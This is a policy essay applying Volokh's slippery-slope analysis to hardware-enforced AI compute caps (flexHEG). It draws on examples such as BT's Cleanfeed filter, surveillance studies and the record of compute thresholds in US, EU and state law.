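An international system for checking dangerous training is one of the designers' goals, so they don't concede that the outcome is bad. They call the sequence hypothetical and don't say that each step makes the next inevitable. The international stage depends on major governments deciding they need to coordinate. The path gives someone who wants secure data centres but no international regime a good reason for caution. Someone who would accept international checks but not a remote shut-off has less reason, because the path doesn't require a shut-off.

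### How a binding limit can win support

A policy A that most people want can fail because some of them fear it will lead to B. Volokh calls this the slippery slope inefficiency, and one of his remedies is to make B harder to adopt. If courts recognised a constitutional right to own guns, gun owners would have less reason to fear that registration would lead to confiscation, and some of them could support registration. A limit that blocks one law can therefore increase support for another, at least among people who trust the courts. Volokh thinks the limits in the US constitution made federal power more acceptable in this way, and probably slowed its growth without preventing it. He also warns that a new right could start its own slippery slope, because it might change attitudes so much that judges or voters later abolished registration too.

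An imperfect limit can be enough to justify building a control. Suppose a location check does 10 units of good but makes a harm of 100 units 20 percentage points more likely. A critic should oppose the check, because it adds 20 units of expected harm. But if a binding limit would prevent the harm in more than half of the cases where the check would otherwise cause it, the added expected harm falls below 10 units and the critic should support the check.

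Aarne and Petrie suggest that states could write protections against abuse into their laws or even their constitutions. A clause in the Chip Security Act forbidding kill switches would reassure critics more than simply not requiring them. A later Congress could repeal the clause, but supporters of repeal would have to win a vote.

Volokh also suggests packages in which both sides win something. CNAS has proposed such a bargain to get the hardware developed. The Commerce Department would promise chip firms better access to export markets if they built in the security features, perhaps by agreeing not to extend export controls to new countries. A firm worried about where the features might lead would at least get something in return. But Volokh asks whether such deals can bind later legislatures. In this case, a later administration might be able to withdraw the market access, while the features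 would stay in the chips for as long as anyone used them.

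## Whether the first control makes the next one cheaper

Once manufacturers have built a control into a chip, later governments can use it without paying for it again. Vipra's warning about easy shutdowns relies on this cost-lowering slope, which can lead to further controls even if nobody changes their mind about whether those controls are right.

### Volokh's street cameras

Volokh illustrates this with an imaginary proposal to put video cameras on street lamps. Under policy A, the police wipe the recordings every day and don't use face recognition. Under policy B, they keep the recordings permanently and add face recognition. If cameras were free, 20% of voters would want none, 20% would want A but not B, and 60% would want B and accept A as second best. But cameras are expensive, and the cost puts off 30% of the voters in each of the two groups that want them.

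| What voters want | Share of all voters | Put off by the cost | Still in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cameras | 20% | – | – |
| Plain cameras only | 20% | 6% | 14% |
| Cameras with face recognition | 60% | 18% | 42% |

A direct vote for cameras with face recognition gets 42% and fails. Plain cameras pass with 56%, made up of the same 42% and another 14% who want cameras without face recognition. A few years later, someone proposes adding face recognition. The government has already bought and wired up the cameras, so Volokh assumes that the change costs nothing extra. The 18% who objected only to the cost now support it, and it passes with 60%. Nobody has changed their principles, but the 14% who wanted only plain cameras have helped bring about the outcome they least wanted.

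Whether plain cameras lead to face recognition depends on how many voters like each in principle and how many of them the cost puts off. Suppose a proposal needs 55% of the vote to pass. If the cost put off fewer than about 8% of supporters, face recognition would pass at the first attempt, and installing plain cameras first would have made no difference. If it put off more than about 31%, the plain cameras would fail too. And if only half of voters liked face recognition in principle, it would fail even if it were free, because lowering the cost wins over only people who already wanted it.

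When the majority is thin, even a small remaining cost can stop B. If adding face recognition still cost enough to put off a tenth of its supporters, it would get 54% and fail. Volokh mentions in *Slippery Slope June* that a government could deliberately keep B expensive by buying cameras that don't work with the technology B needs.

### What a two-thirds rule would block

The law that funds the cameras could instead require a two-thirds majority for any later change. Face recognition, with 60% support, would then fail.

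But the same rule could block the repair of a bad law. Suppose victims often report crimes two days later, after the police have wiped the recordings, and 60% of voters want to keep recordings for three days. Their proposal would fail too. Exempting repairs from the rule wouldn't solve this, because someone who fears permanent storage may see three days as a step towards it.

The rule also has to be hard to repeal. If a 55% vote is enough to repeal it, the 60% who want face recognition will repeal it before voting for face recognition. Once face recognition is in place, removing the cameras would be difficult even without a two-thirds rule, since only 40% would vote to remove them. Volokh explains in *Cost-Lowering Slippery Slopes as Multi-Peaked Preferences Slippery Slopes* that the voters who objected to the cost no longer have a reason to prefer no cameras, because the money has already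 been spent.

The states that sign updates for flexHEG chips would face the same choice. Suppose there are nine of them and six must agree to any update. Five states could not lower the cap on their own, but they also could not close a loophole that lets developers disguise extra training, and the cap may stop working as a result. The states could let five signers raise the cap but require six for anything stricter. That would make it easier to correct a cap that was too low, but closing the loophole would still take six.

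### Experience and legal powers

A can also make B easier by teaching the government how to do B well. Volokh's example is school choice, in which public money helps parents pay for private schools. Some people oppose a national programme on principle, and others like the idea but expect the government to run it badly. A small trial that works well may win over those who doubted the government's competence. Someone who likes the trial but opposes the national programme might therefore vote against both, reasoning, in Volokh's words, that the government "ought not learn how to efficiently do bad things".

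After running a high compute cap for a few years, officials would know how often the devices fail and how developers try to hide computation. Some people who had doubted that a strict cap could work might then support one. But Volokh notes that a trial that fails completely may make voters more sceptical of the larger programme, and a cap that kept halting legitimate training runs could do the same.

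Information can also make a control legally easier to enforce. In the United States, the police can't search every house for guns, because the Constitution forbids general searches. If gun owners have registered their guns, a judge may accept the register as grounds for searching their homes, which would make a later ban much easier to enforce. A register of AI chips might similarly help an official get a warrant to search a particular data centre.

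Volokh points out that confiscation eventually followed gun registration in England, New York City and Australia. He thinks registration probably made confiscation easier, and so more likely, but says we can't be sure that registration helped cause it.

### BT's Cleanfeed filter

A British internet filter provides better evidence, because a High Court judge recorded what role its cost played. BT, one of Britain's main internet providers, launched Cleanfeed in 2004 to block images of child sexual abuse. Cleanfeed first checks whether a customer's request is going to a server that hosts anything on a list of web addresses, which the Internet Watch Foundation updates twice a day. If it is, Cleanfeed then checks the exact address, so BT can block one page without blocking other sites on the same server. The judge, Arnold (2014), wrote in *Cartier International AG & Ors v British Sky Broadcasting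 Ltd & Ors* that BT spent a six-figure sum on the system and the same again on renewals and upgrades.

In 2011, six film companies asked the High Court to make BT block Newzbin2, a website that helped people find pirated films. Silicon UK reported that BT argued this would be the "thin end of the wedge". But according to Rose's *High Court orders ISP to Block Access to Infringing Website*, BT admitted that the blocking was feasible and not particularly expensive.

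Arnold (2011), in *Twentieth Century Fox Film Corporation and others -v- British Telecommunications PLC*, ruled for the film companies. One reason he gave was that the cost to BT "would be modest and proportionate", in a passage reproduced in ISPreview's *Court Ruling Forces UK ISP BT to Block Piracy Websites* (2011). The final order let BT comply by using Cleanfeed, as a security researcher pointed out in Light Blue Touchpaper's *Will LBT be blocked?*

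BT estimated that the block would cost about £5,000 to set up and £100 for each later notification, according to ISPreview's *Court Gives UK ISP BT 14 Days to Block the Newzbin2 Piracy* (2011). Cleanfeed had cost at least £100,000, so by that estimate its first use against piracy cost no more than a twentieth as much. BT probably underestimated the cost of later notifications. By 2014 each took about 14 hours of staff time, though Arnold thought it unclear whether BT had exceeded its estimate.

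Record companies and football's Premier League soon obtained their own orders. The copyright orders that Arnold listed in October 2014 covered 41 websites, and applications for another 36 were pending.

The 2014 case extended blocking to trade marks. Richemont, which owns Cartier and Montblanc, wanted the five largest providers to block six websites that sold counterfeits. Parliament had passed a specific law for blocking sites on copyright grounds but not on trade mark grounds, yet Arnold found that he had the power to do it. He observed that the providers already had blocking technology and that "much of the capital investment in that technology has been made for other reasons", particularly to block abuse images and to offer parental controls. One more order would therefore cost each provider relatively little.

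The providers replied that Arnold should consider the combined cost of all the orders. He agreed, and he was troubled that Richemont alone had confirmed about 46,000 infringing websites, but he granted the orders "after some hesitation". When each new use costs little, the person deciding on it may never face the total cost.

The case is weaker evidence than it first appears that one control lowers the cost of the next. Only two of the five providers, BT and Virgin, used their abuse-image filters for copyright blocking. Sky spent a six-figure sum on a separate system, and TalkTalk used equipment it had bought for parental controls. The courts ordered all five to block pirate sites, so a reusable filter was not essential. In 2003, a year before Cleanfeed existed, Parliament had already given judges the power to order such blocking. Cleanfeed probably made the first order easier to justify,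 but piracy blocking might well have come without it.

In 2018 the Supreme Court decided that trade mark owners must repay providers for the cost of complying with these orders, according to UKSC Blog's *New Judgment* (2018). JD Supra explained that the decision also applies to copyright. This made new blocks more expensive for the companies requesting them, but perhaps not by much. In 2014 film studios were already spending about £14,000 per website on an unopposed application and £3,600 a year on monitoring, while Sky put its own cost of carrying out an order at a few hundred pounds, so the legal procedure was a bigger obstacle to new blocks than the engineering.

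### Efficient taxes and the size of government

Economists have studied a similar question about taxes. A tax costs people more than the money it raises because it also discourages some useful work and trade, an extra loss called a deadweight cost. Suppose a clumsy tax costs people £140 for every £100 it raises, and a better one costs them £110. A £100 public programme worth £120 to voters is worth having only under the better tax.

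In Becker and Mulligan's model (*Deadweight Costs and the Size of Government*, 2003), more efficient taxes reduce the political pressure to limit the size of government, so both taxes and spending rise. The National Bureau of Economic Research's summary of the study, *More Efficient Tax Systems Lead to Bigger Government*, explains that taxpayers resist increases in flat tax rates less than increases in less efficient taxes.

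In the early version, from 1998, Becker and Mulligan compared a broad sample of countries between 1973 and 1990. Countries with broad taxes and fairly flat rates tended to have larger governments. But a country that wants a large government also has a good reason to choose efficient taxes, so the comparison can't show which caused the other. Becker and Mulligan therefore also looked at wars, oil shocks and grants between governments, which can change spending or revenue for reasons that have little to do with how a country designs its taxes.

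Becker and Mulligan concluded in 1998 that cause and effect ran "not from spending to tax structures". In the summary of the 2003 version they wrote "not only", which leaves room for spending to have some influence on tax structures. The study therefore gives some support to the idea that people use a tool more when it is cheaper. It doesn't show that the extra use is bad, since voters may be getting programmes they want.

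Petrie and Aarne want their flexHEG design to be similarly efficient, with few false alarms and little effect on developers' work. Their rough guess is that an extra cost of 1–2% would be acceptable in typical cases, and 5% if regulations required it. If they succeed, AI companies will have less reason to resist each new rule.

### What a cap would already have paid for

Volokh suggests asking what information, tools, experience and legal power the first control would give the government, and what these would make easier to do next. A flexHEG cap would provide a lot of tools. Petrie and Aarne want the device to run general-purpose logic and keep accurate time, as well as count computation and halt the chip. Enforcing many rules that nobody has yet agreed to would then require only new software.

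The table assumes a working cap on specialised AI chips is already in place. The ratings in the last column are rough judgements about engineering and administration, and exclude the harm each outcome would do.

| Feared outcome | Already paid for | Still to build | Remaining cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lower cap | Counting, halting and updates | A new number, signed by the required parties | Very low |
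| Small clusters of the same chips covered | The devices and the update system | A new rule, and staff to handle mistakes and exemptions | Low |
| Home computers covered | A tested design | New hardware for each type of chip, and years of waiting for old machines to go out of use | High |
| Licences for ordinary use | A clock, signature checks and the power to halt work | A service that issues and renews licences | Low to moderate |
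| Remote shut-off of one owner's chips | The same, plus a unique key in each device | A licence rule and a list of who owns which device | Low |
| Charging customers to unlock performance | Control over how the chip runs | A payment system and a new ruleset | Low |
| Political control over what people compute | Access to the chip's instructions and data | A reliable way to judge purpose | High |

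A government wouldn't need flexHEG for all of these, since a firmware update might be enough to add licences to existing chips. Ansari also describes a proposal to scatter 10,000 small licence-checking circuits across a chip, using less than 1% of the area of an H100. These are simpler ways to get licences or a shut-off, but a cap on a whole training run needs flexHEG. Having flexHEG in place would therefore probably do more to make it easier to tighten a cap than to add a shut-off.

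How much the first control saves also depends on whom the government wants to control. Petrie and Aarne explain that an attacker can sometimes load unauthorised firmware by disturbing a chip's voltage while it checks the firmware's signature. A hostile state might do this to thousands of chips, which tamper-resistant enclosures are meant to prevent. A company would find it harder to hide such an effort from its own government. Governments can also get information about domestic companies from cloud providers, which already record computing time, chip types and power use for billing. Much of what a government needs to control domestic companies is therefore already cheap.

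### Rules about what a computation is for

A chip can count the operations it performs, but the count doesn't show what they are for. Two companies could train identical models on the same text, one to answer customers' questions and the other to write propaganda, and their chips would perform the same operations. Petrie and Aarne expect that access to a chip's memory could help verify claims about a model's design, but no one can tell from the design how the model's owner will use it.

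Even recognising AI training is difficult. Ansari reports that software has identified it with 95% accuracy across ten types of model, using signs such as power consumption and network traffic, but nobody has systematically tested this method against people who disguise their work. Power readings alone can't distinguish AI training from climate simulations or financial modelling.

Software that detects AI training with 95% accuracy can still raise many false alarms. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 computing jobs are AI training, and the software misclassifies 5% of each kind of job. It will correctly flag about 48 training jobs and wrongly flag about 48 others. If the chips halted every flagged job, about half of the jobs they stopped would not be AI training.

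An easier way to control purpose is to require approval in advance. The designers proposed signatures for permanently allowed jobs, and a government could use these to make chips refuse any job it had not signed. Officials would judge a job's purpose from the application, and the chip would only have to check the signature. This might take fairly little work for a few enormous training runs a year, but for ordinary computing it would need a large bureaucracy and would delay a great deal of harmless work.

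### A limit fixed at manufacture

Engineers could make a cap much harder to lower by writing it into permanent memory at the factory. This is like buying cameras that don't work with face recognition. A government that later wanted a lower cap would need new chips, and the old ones would remain useful for frontier training for roughly another three or four years.

The drawback is that nobody could raise the cap either. Ansari reports that the computation used to train frontier models has doubled about every six months. At that rate, a cap set at ten times today's largest training run would start to limit training in about 20 months. The designers would have to either set the cap so high that it did little for years or accept that it might soon block training that few people consider dangerous.

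If only the cap's value were permanent, a government could still add other controls, such as a licence requirement, by updating the rest of the firmware. Making all the firmware permanent would prevent this, but it would also prevent security repairs.

A fixed minimum is a better compromise. The signers could move the cap up or down, but the device would reject any update that set it below, say, 10²⁵ FLOP or required a licence for smaller jobs. The signers could then raise the cap as models grow, and a later government would have to replace the hardware to restrict smaller ones. Supporters of the cap would have to accept that the signers could never stop a dangerous model trained with less computation than the minimum.

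### Where the lower cost matters most

If the hardware is free, a B such as a deep cut in the cap would be easy to carry out, but it would still stop AI companies from training their largest models. They would have almost as much reason to fight the cut as if the government still had to build the hardware. In Volokh's example, by contrast, the voters who changed sides had objected only to the price of the cameras.

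Hardware that makes B easier to carry out therefore matters most when B affects few people and difficulty was the main obstacle. Refusing to renew one small company's licence would take little work and might provoke little opposition. Vipra is right that controls that can halt chips would make shutdowns easy, and the most likely victims are people with few allies. To estimate the risk that flexHEG adds, a critic should still subtract the risk that a government would shut down the same people using simpler licences.

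Critics who fear a stricter cap are right that engineering would no longer prevent one once the device is in place. They have a strong reason to demand a fixed minimum for the cap before accepting the device, because if the only safeguard is the number in the ruleset, a coalition large enough to sign updates could remove it with almost no effort.

The cost argument gives much less support to Thierer's fear of authoritarian control over computation in general. A government with a working cap on AI chips would still have to put new hardware into ordinary computers and find some way to judge what people were using them for, and having the cap would make neither much cheaper.

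## Whether each tightening comes to look small

Cheap hardware would make a lower cap easier to impose, but someone would still have to want one. Critics often expect a baseline shift, in which people come to treat the first cap as normal and then see the next cut as minor. The columnist Charles Krauthammer, who wanted a total gun ban, hoped a ban on assault weapons would cause such a shift. He thought the ban's only real justification was to "desensitize the public" before confiscation.

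Volokh quotes him in *Attitude-Altering Slippery Slopes*, on The Volokh Conspiracy, and asks why people wouldn't accept each step until they reached the level they wanted and then stop. Volokh's answers describe separate processes that the phrase "shifted baseline" conflates. People may take a law's existence as evidence that it is right, ignore changes too small to fight, or prefer whatever has become the middle option.

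### Taking a law as evidence that it is right

After the attacks of September 2001, Congress considered letting the government track without a warrant which email addresses and web pages a person used. In 1979 the Supreme Court had ruled that similar tracking of dialled telephone numbers was constitutional. Supporters said the new power was just the internet version of the old one. Opponents replied that a list of web pages also reveals what someone is reading about. But Volokh points out that few people on either side asked whether the telephone tracking was right, a question the court had not decided.

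This habit can be sensible. Someone who knows only that the drug peyote is illegal may reasonably infer that it is dangerous, because Congress probably consulted experts. Volokh suggests, without claiming proof, that the effect is strongest when a swing group has no firm views, voters are pragmatists rather than ideologues, they trust the lawmakers, and the subject seems to need expertise.

Compute caps are technical, and few voters have firm views on the difference between 10²⁶ and 10²⁷ FLOP. It is less clear that voters would trust a cap, since one that large AI companies helped to write might look like a special-interest deal.

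Even a trusting voter may not draw the conclusion critics fear, that the cap should be lower. If experts chose a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP, that is evidence that governments should limit training, but also that 10²⁷ is the right limit. The telephone ruling helped people argue for applying an accepted power to something new. Similarly, a cap seems more likely to make it easier to argue for covering more chips than to persuade anyone that its own number is too high.

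Some changes of mind are also improvements. People who oppose a market in human organs, for example, might change their view after seeing a limited one work well. In *The Attitude-Altering Slippery Slope and Extremeness Aversion Behavioral Effects*, Volokh says that someone who opposes a later step can still support the first step if they doubt their own judgement of the later one and expect that whatever persuades others to accept it would persuade them too. This reasoning doesn't apply to a critic who is sure that a low cap would be a disaster.

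### Ignoring changes too small to fight

Volokh writes in *Small Change Tolerance Slippery Slopes* that most people would not care much about a proposal to ban .50-calibre rifles, which hardly anyone owns. The ban could pass without anyone changing their mind. Voters have little time for politics and save it for big changes, and reporters lose interest by the sixth or seventh step in a series. On small matters, voters may also defer to politicians or interest groups they generally trust. A committed minority can then win, in small steps, a change it could never have won in a single vote.

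Some legal scholars think this has already happened to privacy. *Privacy Nicks* (2024) argues that even the strongest privacy laws leave people more exposed to surveillance. Under a more hopeful theory from Kerr, another legal scholar, courts tighten protections whenever new tools give the police much more power, restoring the old balance. *Privacy Nicks* replies that current surveillance law makes this rebalancing impossible.

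Small cuts to a compute cap could add up quickly. If the signers cut it by a fifth at every quarterly update, it would fall from 10²⁷ to below 10²⁵ FLOP in 21 updates, a little over five years. The cuts would go unnoticed only if the people affected ignored each one and nobody tracked the total. Cuts to a cap are much easier to track than losses of privacy, because anyone can compare today's number with the original.

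A series of small steps can also provoke more opposition than one large step. Volokh gives the example of voters who hate any tax increase. It might be easier to raise a tax from 20% to 40% in one big fight than to win ten fights over 2 percentage points each.

### Preferring the middle option

In an experiment that Volokh describes, people judged which of two cameras was the better deal, and half chose the mid-level model over the cheap one. When another group could also choose an expensive model, more than two and a half times as many people chose the mid-level camera as the cheap one. Researchers have found the same effect in mock juries' legal decisions.

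The same thing could happen with laws. If the options are no handgun ban, a ban on small, cheap handguns and a ban on all handguns, the last looks extreme. After the narrow ban passes, the debate may be about keeping it, banning all handguns or banning all firearms, and the ban on all handguns is then the middle option.

A compute cap of 10²⁶ FLOP might look extreme when the alternatives are 10²⁷ and no cap. If 10²⁷ became law and someone then proposed 10²⁵, 10²⁶ would look like a compromise. This shift would happen only if people stopped arguing for no cap, which seems unlikely while AI companies have reason to keep asking for repeal.

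Campaigners have also proposed limits far below 10²⁶ already, without waiting for a first cap. If those proposals make 10²⁶ look moderate, they do so whether or not anyone adopts 10²⁷ first. In the test for weighing A against B, they then raise the probability of B both with and without A, so critics can't count the whole effect against A.

### How students widened a category

Some direct evidence suggests that accepting one case makes people more willing to accept the next. Corner, Hahn and Oaksford (2006), in *The Slippery Slope Argument*, gave 60 psychology students an invented story about Finland, where areas with an "unusually high number" of large animal species were protected from housebuilding. Thirty of them had to decide whether an area with 179 species qualified. Fifteen of these were told that an area with 218 species had already qualified, and none protected the new area. The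 other 15 were told that an area with 194 species had qualified, and 11 protected it.

The students seem to have followed the nearest decided case. They also knew that an area with 149 species had failed. The new area had 179 species, which is closer to 149 than to 218, but closer still to 194.

The remaining 30 students read a slippery slope argument that the first area should not be protected because that would lead to protecting the second. They rated how convincing it was on a scale from 0 to 10. The average was 4.0 when the first area had 194 species, the case in which others had actually slipped, and 2.6 when it had 218. The difference is about three-quarters of a standard deviation, which is fairly large, but the groups were small.

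Corner, Hahn and Oaksford (2011), in *The psychological mechanism of the slippery slope argument*, reported further experiments with similar results. The more similar the two ends of a slope are, the more likely people are to put them in the same category, and the stronger they find the argument. In a correlational analysis, people who were more confident that two things belonged in the same category also found the argument stronger.

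The students had to guess where "unusually high" began, whereas a compute cap has an exact limit. But the reason for the cap may still be vague. If officials treat a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP as dangerous, a run of 8 × 10²⁶ will probably seem dangerous too. The experiment also suggests where the tightening might stop. Models that people already use every day without disaster are settled cases on the safe side, much as the area with 149 species was a settled case for the students. A government would find it harder to persuade people that training another model of that size was dangerous.

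Unlike legislators, these students judged alone, with nothing at stake and nobody arguing the other side, and they decided whether something fitted a category rather than whether to restrict it. The experiments show that a precedent can shift individual judgements, but they don't measure how many votes it would shift. A few swing votes can decide the outcome, so even a much weaker effect could matter. Anderson et al. (2025), in *And the Next Thing You Know*, note that little experimental work exists on slippery slope thinking, and that much of it is about which arguments people find persuasive, not which slopes they go down.

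### From a small request to a large one

Salespeople have long believed that a customer who agrees to something small will then agree to something bigger. Freedman and Fraser tested this in 1966 by telephoning women at home and asking them eight questions about household soap. A few days later, they asked the women to let a team of men spend two hours listing the products in their cupboards. Of the 36 women who had answered the questions, 53% agreed, compared with 22% of the 36 who had received no earlier call.

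A later meta-analysis, *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies*, found a much weaker effect, with a correlation of 0.17, and called it small even under the best conditions. If half of all people agree to the larger request, those who got the small request first are about 17 percentage points more likely to agree than those who didn't. The effect also required a prosocial topic. A cap presented as a safety measure might qualify, but charging customers to unlock their chips would not.

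The time between the two requests made no difference in the meta-analysis, which supports the critics' case, since years may pass between A and B. But the effect did depend on whether the first request came with an incentive. The usual explanation is that people who say yes come to see themselves as helpful, and a payment gives them another reason for having agreed. A chip company that accepted security features in return for better access to export markets would also have another reason for having agreed.

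Agreeing to the small request may not be what makes people more likely to agree to the large one. In another experiment, Freedman and Fraser asked people to display a small sign, and later to put up a big one in their front yard. A Macmillan Learning post for psychology teachers points out that the results included people whether or not they had agreed to the small request.

In these experiments, the same person receives both requests. A legislator who voted for a high cap may want to seem consistent when a lower one comes up, but a successor who never voted for the first cap has no such reason. The research is therefore more useful for predicting what one official will do over a few months than what a country will do over ten years.

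### Whether living with surveillance makes people accept it

The available studies have conflicting results. They are also much weaker than the ideal study, which would randomly assign some people to live under surveillance for years and compare their views with everyone else's.

In *Digital alarm system with safety sensor and camera in special housing facilities*, older residents said their discomfort with a camera in their rooms had faded. Some had learned to switch it off when they had visitors, so they may have been getting used to a device they could control. *Pervasive Computing Technologies to Continuously Assess Alzheimer's Disease Progression and Intervention Efficacy* reports that almost 75% of volunteers with sensors in their homes accepted the monitoring, but 60% had concerns about privacy and security, and these concerns increased after a year.

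Surveys often find that familiarity and acceptance go together. In *Mind the Gap* (2026), people who knew more about camera glasses worried less about privacy, though wearers and bystanders who were very familiar with the glasses still disagreed. *Understanding Attitudes Toward Police Surveillance* (Conrey and Haney, 2024) found that people who used more surveillance-related consumer technology were more accepting of police surveillance. But people who don't mind being watched are also more likely to buy such devices, so these results can't show that using the devices changed anyone's mind.

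*AI Eyes on the Road* (2025) found very similar attitudes to ordinary traffic cameras in China, Europe and the United States, and suggested that decades of exposure may have created a shared baseline. The attitudes could also be similar because drivers in all three places find the cameras useful.

In a randomised experiment, *Dataveillance inhibits legitimate communication* (Festic, Büchi and colleagues, 2026) found an effect closer to the opposite of desensitisation. The researchers followed 827 people in German-speaking Switzerland for six weeks. At each of 19 prompts, they randomly chose whether a participant would read an account of how companies or governments collect personal data. People felt less comfortable searching for information, sharing opinions and disclosing personal details online when they had been reading more of these accounts than usual. Those who read more overall were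 not reliably less comfortable than others. Because the experiment tested reminders of surveillance, it can't rule out that people get used to surveillance when nobody reminds them of it.

The evidence over decades is also mixed. Bolin and his co-authors surveyed 3,221 people and proposed a "surveillance survival paradox", in which people who experienced surveillance under a past dictatorship tend to be less critical of surveillance today. But Lichter, Loeffler and Siegloch (2019) found that long after reunification, East Germans trusted institutions less in areas where the secret police had used more spies. Lower trust should make people less willing to assume that a law is right because it exists, so heavy surveillance might make that kind of slope less slippery.

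These studies provide little evidence about a compute cap, because most people would never notice living under one. A cap on the largest training runs would affect the daily lives of only a few thousand engineers and executives, who would already have strong opinions about it.

### What has happened to compute thresholds

Governments have been writing training compute into law since 2023, so there is a short record to check.

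| Measure | Threshold in FLOP | What it triggers | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, 2023 | 10²⁶, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data | Reports to the government | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | 10²⁵ | Risk assessment, security and incident reports | Unchanged |
| California's SB 53, 2025 | 10²⁶ | Published safety plans and incident reports, with more duties for large companies | Took effect in January 2026 |
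| New York's RAISE Act, signed 2025 | 10²⁶ | Similar duties for large developers | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| MIRI's draft treaty, 2025 | 10²⁴, with monitoring from 10²² | A ban on larger training runs | No state has adopted it |

None of the main compute thresholds in law has been lowered. One no longer exists, and the others are unchanged. The European Commission raised a related threshold before it took effect. In 2025 it consulted on treating 10²² FLOP as a sign that a model was general-purpose, then chose 10²³ in its final guidelines.

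These numbers could still fall. The Commission can change the 10²⁵ threshold in either direction without a new Act, though the European Parliament or the member states' governments can block the change. The Commission can also apply the extra duties to a model below the threshold. In California, a state agency must recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to update the definitions, but the legislature would have to pass any change.

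California and New York both chose 10²⁶, the number in the federal order, although their governors signed the laws months after Trump had revoked the order. The earlier number seems to have influenced the choice, perhaps because people treated it as right since it already existed, or because copying it saved companies trouble.

The record is too short to reassure anyone about the next twenty years, and it contains no enforced cap. Companies might put up with lowering a reporting threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵, which would give more developers paperwork. They might fight the same change to a ban because it would stop those developers' projects.

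The much lower numbers come from people who wanted a ban from the beginning. Within weeks of the US executive order, Miotti's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed banning AI systems above an agreed threshold. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is an American group that wants to stop anyone from building superintelligent AI for now. Its draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would have a coalition led by the United States and China limit training and track AI chips to verify compliance. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) presents the draft as one example of an agreement that could end the race to superintelligence. There is no sign that either proposal came from people who got used to a higher threshold and then wanted a lower one.

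A fixed threshold can also come to cover more training runs without anyone lowering it. Outside estimates put GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a fifth of the threshold in the executive order. At the pace Ansari reports, the largest training runs grow fivefold in about 14 months. A reporting threshold that once covered nobody then covers the leading companies, and later their smaller rivals. With an enforced cap, anyone who wanted to keep the limit well above current training runs would have to win a vote to raise it.

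### Whether AI companies would overlook small steps

Volokh lists six ways in which gun registration might lead to confiscation, including changed attitudes and a series of steps too small to notice. He finds only two of the six fairly plausible: registration could lower the cost of confiscation, and it could give police new grounds for searches. One likely reason he finds the small steps less plausible is that American gun owners have organisations that treat every such step as a threat.

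AI companies are at least as attentive. A 20% cut in a cap would immediately matter to any company planning a training run near the limit, and such a company can afford lawyers to read every update. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, a stricter California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, even though its threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP was above the estimated compute of any model then released. They objected more to the bill's duties than to the threshold, but they clearly paid attention to the bill even though it didn't affect them yet.

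Opponents of small changes sometimes keep quiet because they don't want to look petty. The Volokh Conspiracy notes that a law is easier to block when its opponents don't mind seeming insistent. A company with billions of dollars at stake probably won't mind, except perhaps just after an accident.

But companies watch only for threats to themselves. A company that already has a powerful model might welcome a lower cap that stopped its rivals from catching up. The largest companies would also have little reason to object if a government extended the rules from clusters of 1,000 chips to clusters of 500, and then 250. Those extensions would affect universities and small firms, many of which would not hear about the change until it applied to them. Officials could describe each extension as closing a loophole, which Volokh identifies as a way for small steps to gain support.

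The small-steps argument is therefore weak when applied to repeated cuts to a cap on the largest training runs, and stronger when applied to a gradual loss of exemptions for small users. Shrinking an exemption by a few hundred chips at a time is much more like banning .50-calibre rifles.

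## Whether one control becomes a precedent for others

A government that wants a new control can point to a similar one it already has. When critics warn that a first control would set a precedent, they may mean that judges would have to follow it, that politicians would cite it, or that other countries would copy it.

The Volokh Conspiracy's *Judicial-Judicial Equality Slippery Slopes and the Extension of Precedent* explains that one court decision sets a precedent for another when the justification for the first also covers the second. A lower court generally has to follow a higher court's ruling even if the judge disagrees with it. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Judicial-Judicial Attitude-Altering Slippery Slopes and the Extension of Precedent* adds that judges may also defer to the policy behind earlier decisions that don't bind them, because they tend to be reluctant to rely on their own moral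 or practical judgement. After a British judge ordered BT to block Newzbin2, other companies soon obtained orders of their own.

Precedent doesn't bind politicians in this way. A legislator can vote for a cap on training and against licences for chips without having to justify the combination in court. The first law can only help persuade people to support later ones, and its effect depends on what they think it was for, as The Volokh Conspiracy notes. Voters who see a compute cap as protection against dangerous AI models may become more willing to support safety tests for models, while those who see it as a way to hold back China may become more willing to support export controls.

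A foreign government has even less reason to follow an American law. It may still copy the law because it seems to work, or because the American example makes its own plans harder to criticise, but it may also do the opposite.

### Vague words and smooth gradients

The legal scholar Frederick Schauer wrote in 1985 that anyone making a slippery slope argument concedes that the decision at hand looks harmless and that its difference from the feared one can be put into words. Rizzo and Whitman quote this definition in *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent* (2003) and try to explain why the first decision might still lead people to make the feared one.

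Schauer's definition of a slippery slope argument excludes the objection that the reason for a decision is too broad. Mayo's *The Role Of Slippery Slope Arguments In Public Policy Debates* repeats Schauer's example of a state that bans the publication of plans for a hydrogen bomb because they could endanger the public. The same reason would let the state ban articles claiming that seat belts are dangerous. The reason already covers both cases, so the second ban doesn't depend on the first leading to it. A court can avoid the problem by giving a narrower reason.

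A narrower reason may not be enough if the cases lie along a smooth gradient. Rizzo and Whitman imagine court cases on a scale from 0 to 1, where judges clearly should act at 1 and clearly should not at 0. The judges treat two cases as similar if they are less than 0.1 apart. They act in a case at 0.95, then in one at 0.90 because it is similar, then in one at 0.85. After 17 steps they act in a case at 0.10, where they should have refused. Each comparison was reasonable, but a chain of similar cases can link two that are not alike. A judge could notice this by looking back at the first case, but it is quicker to compare each new case with the latest one.

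Vague words create gradients like this. A rule that cancels contracts signed under "duress" clearly covers a signature at gunpoint but not ordinary hard bargaining. A threat to reveal an embarrassing secret falls in between, and each ruling on such a threat gives the next judge a case to compare with.

When cases lie along a gradient, precedent can move the law in either direction. If the first cases are near one end and judges refuse to act, the same reasoning may lead them to refuse in cases near the other end. Suppose officials had to decide whether each large training run was "safe". Approving one would make it harder to refuse a slightly larger one, so their precedents could gradually loosen the control.

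### What a FLOP number settles

A cap of 10²⁷ FLOP is much harder to reinterpret than a word like "safe". It allows a run of 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP but not one of 1.1 × 10²⁷, and no judge can lower the limit to 10²⁵ by analogy.

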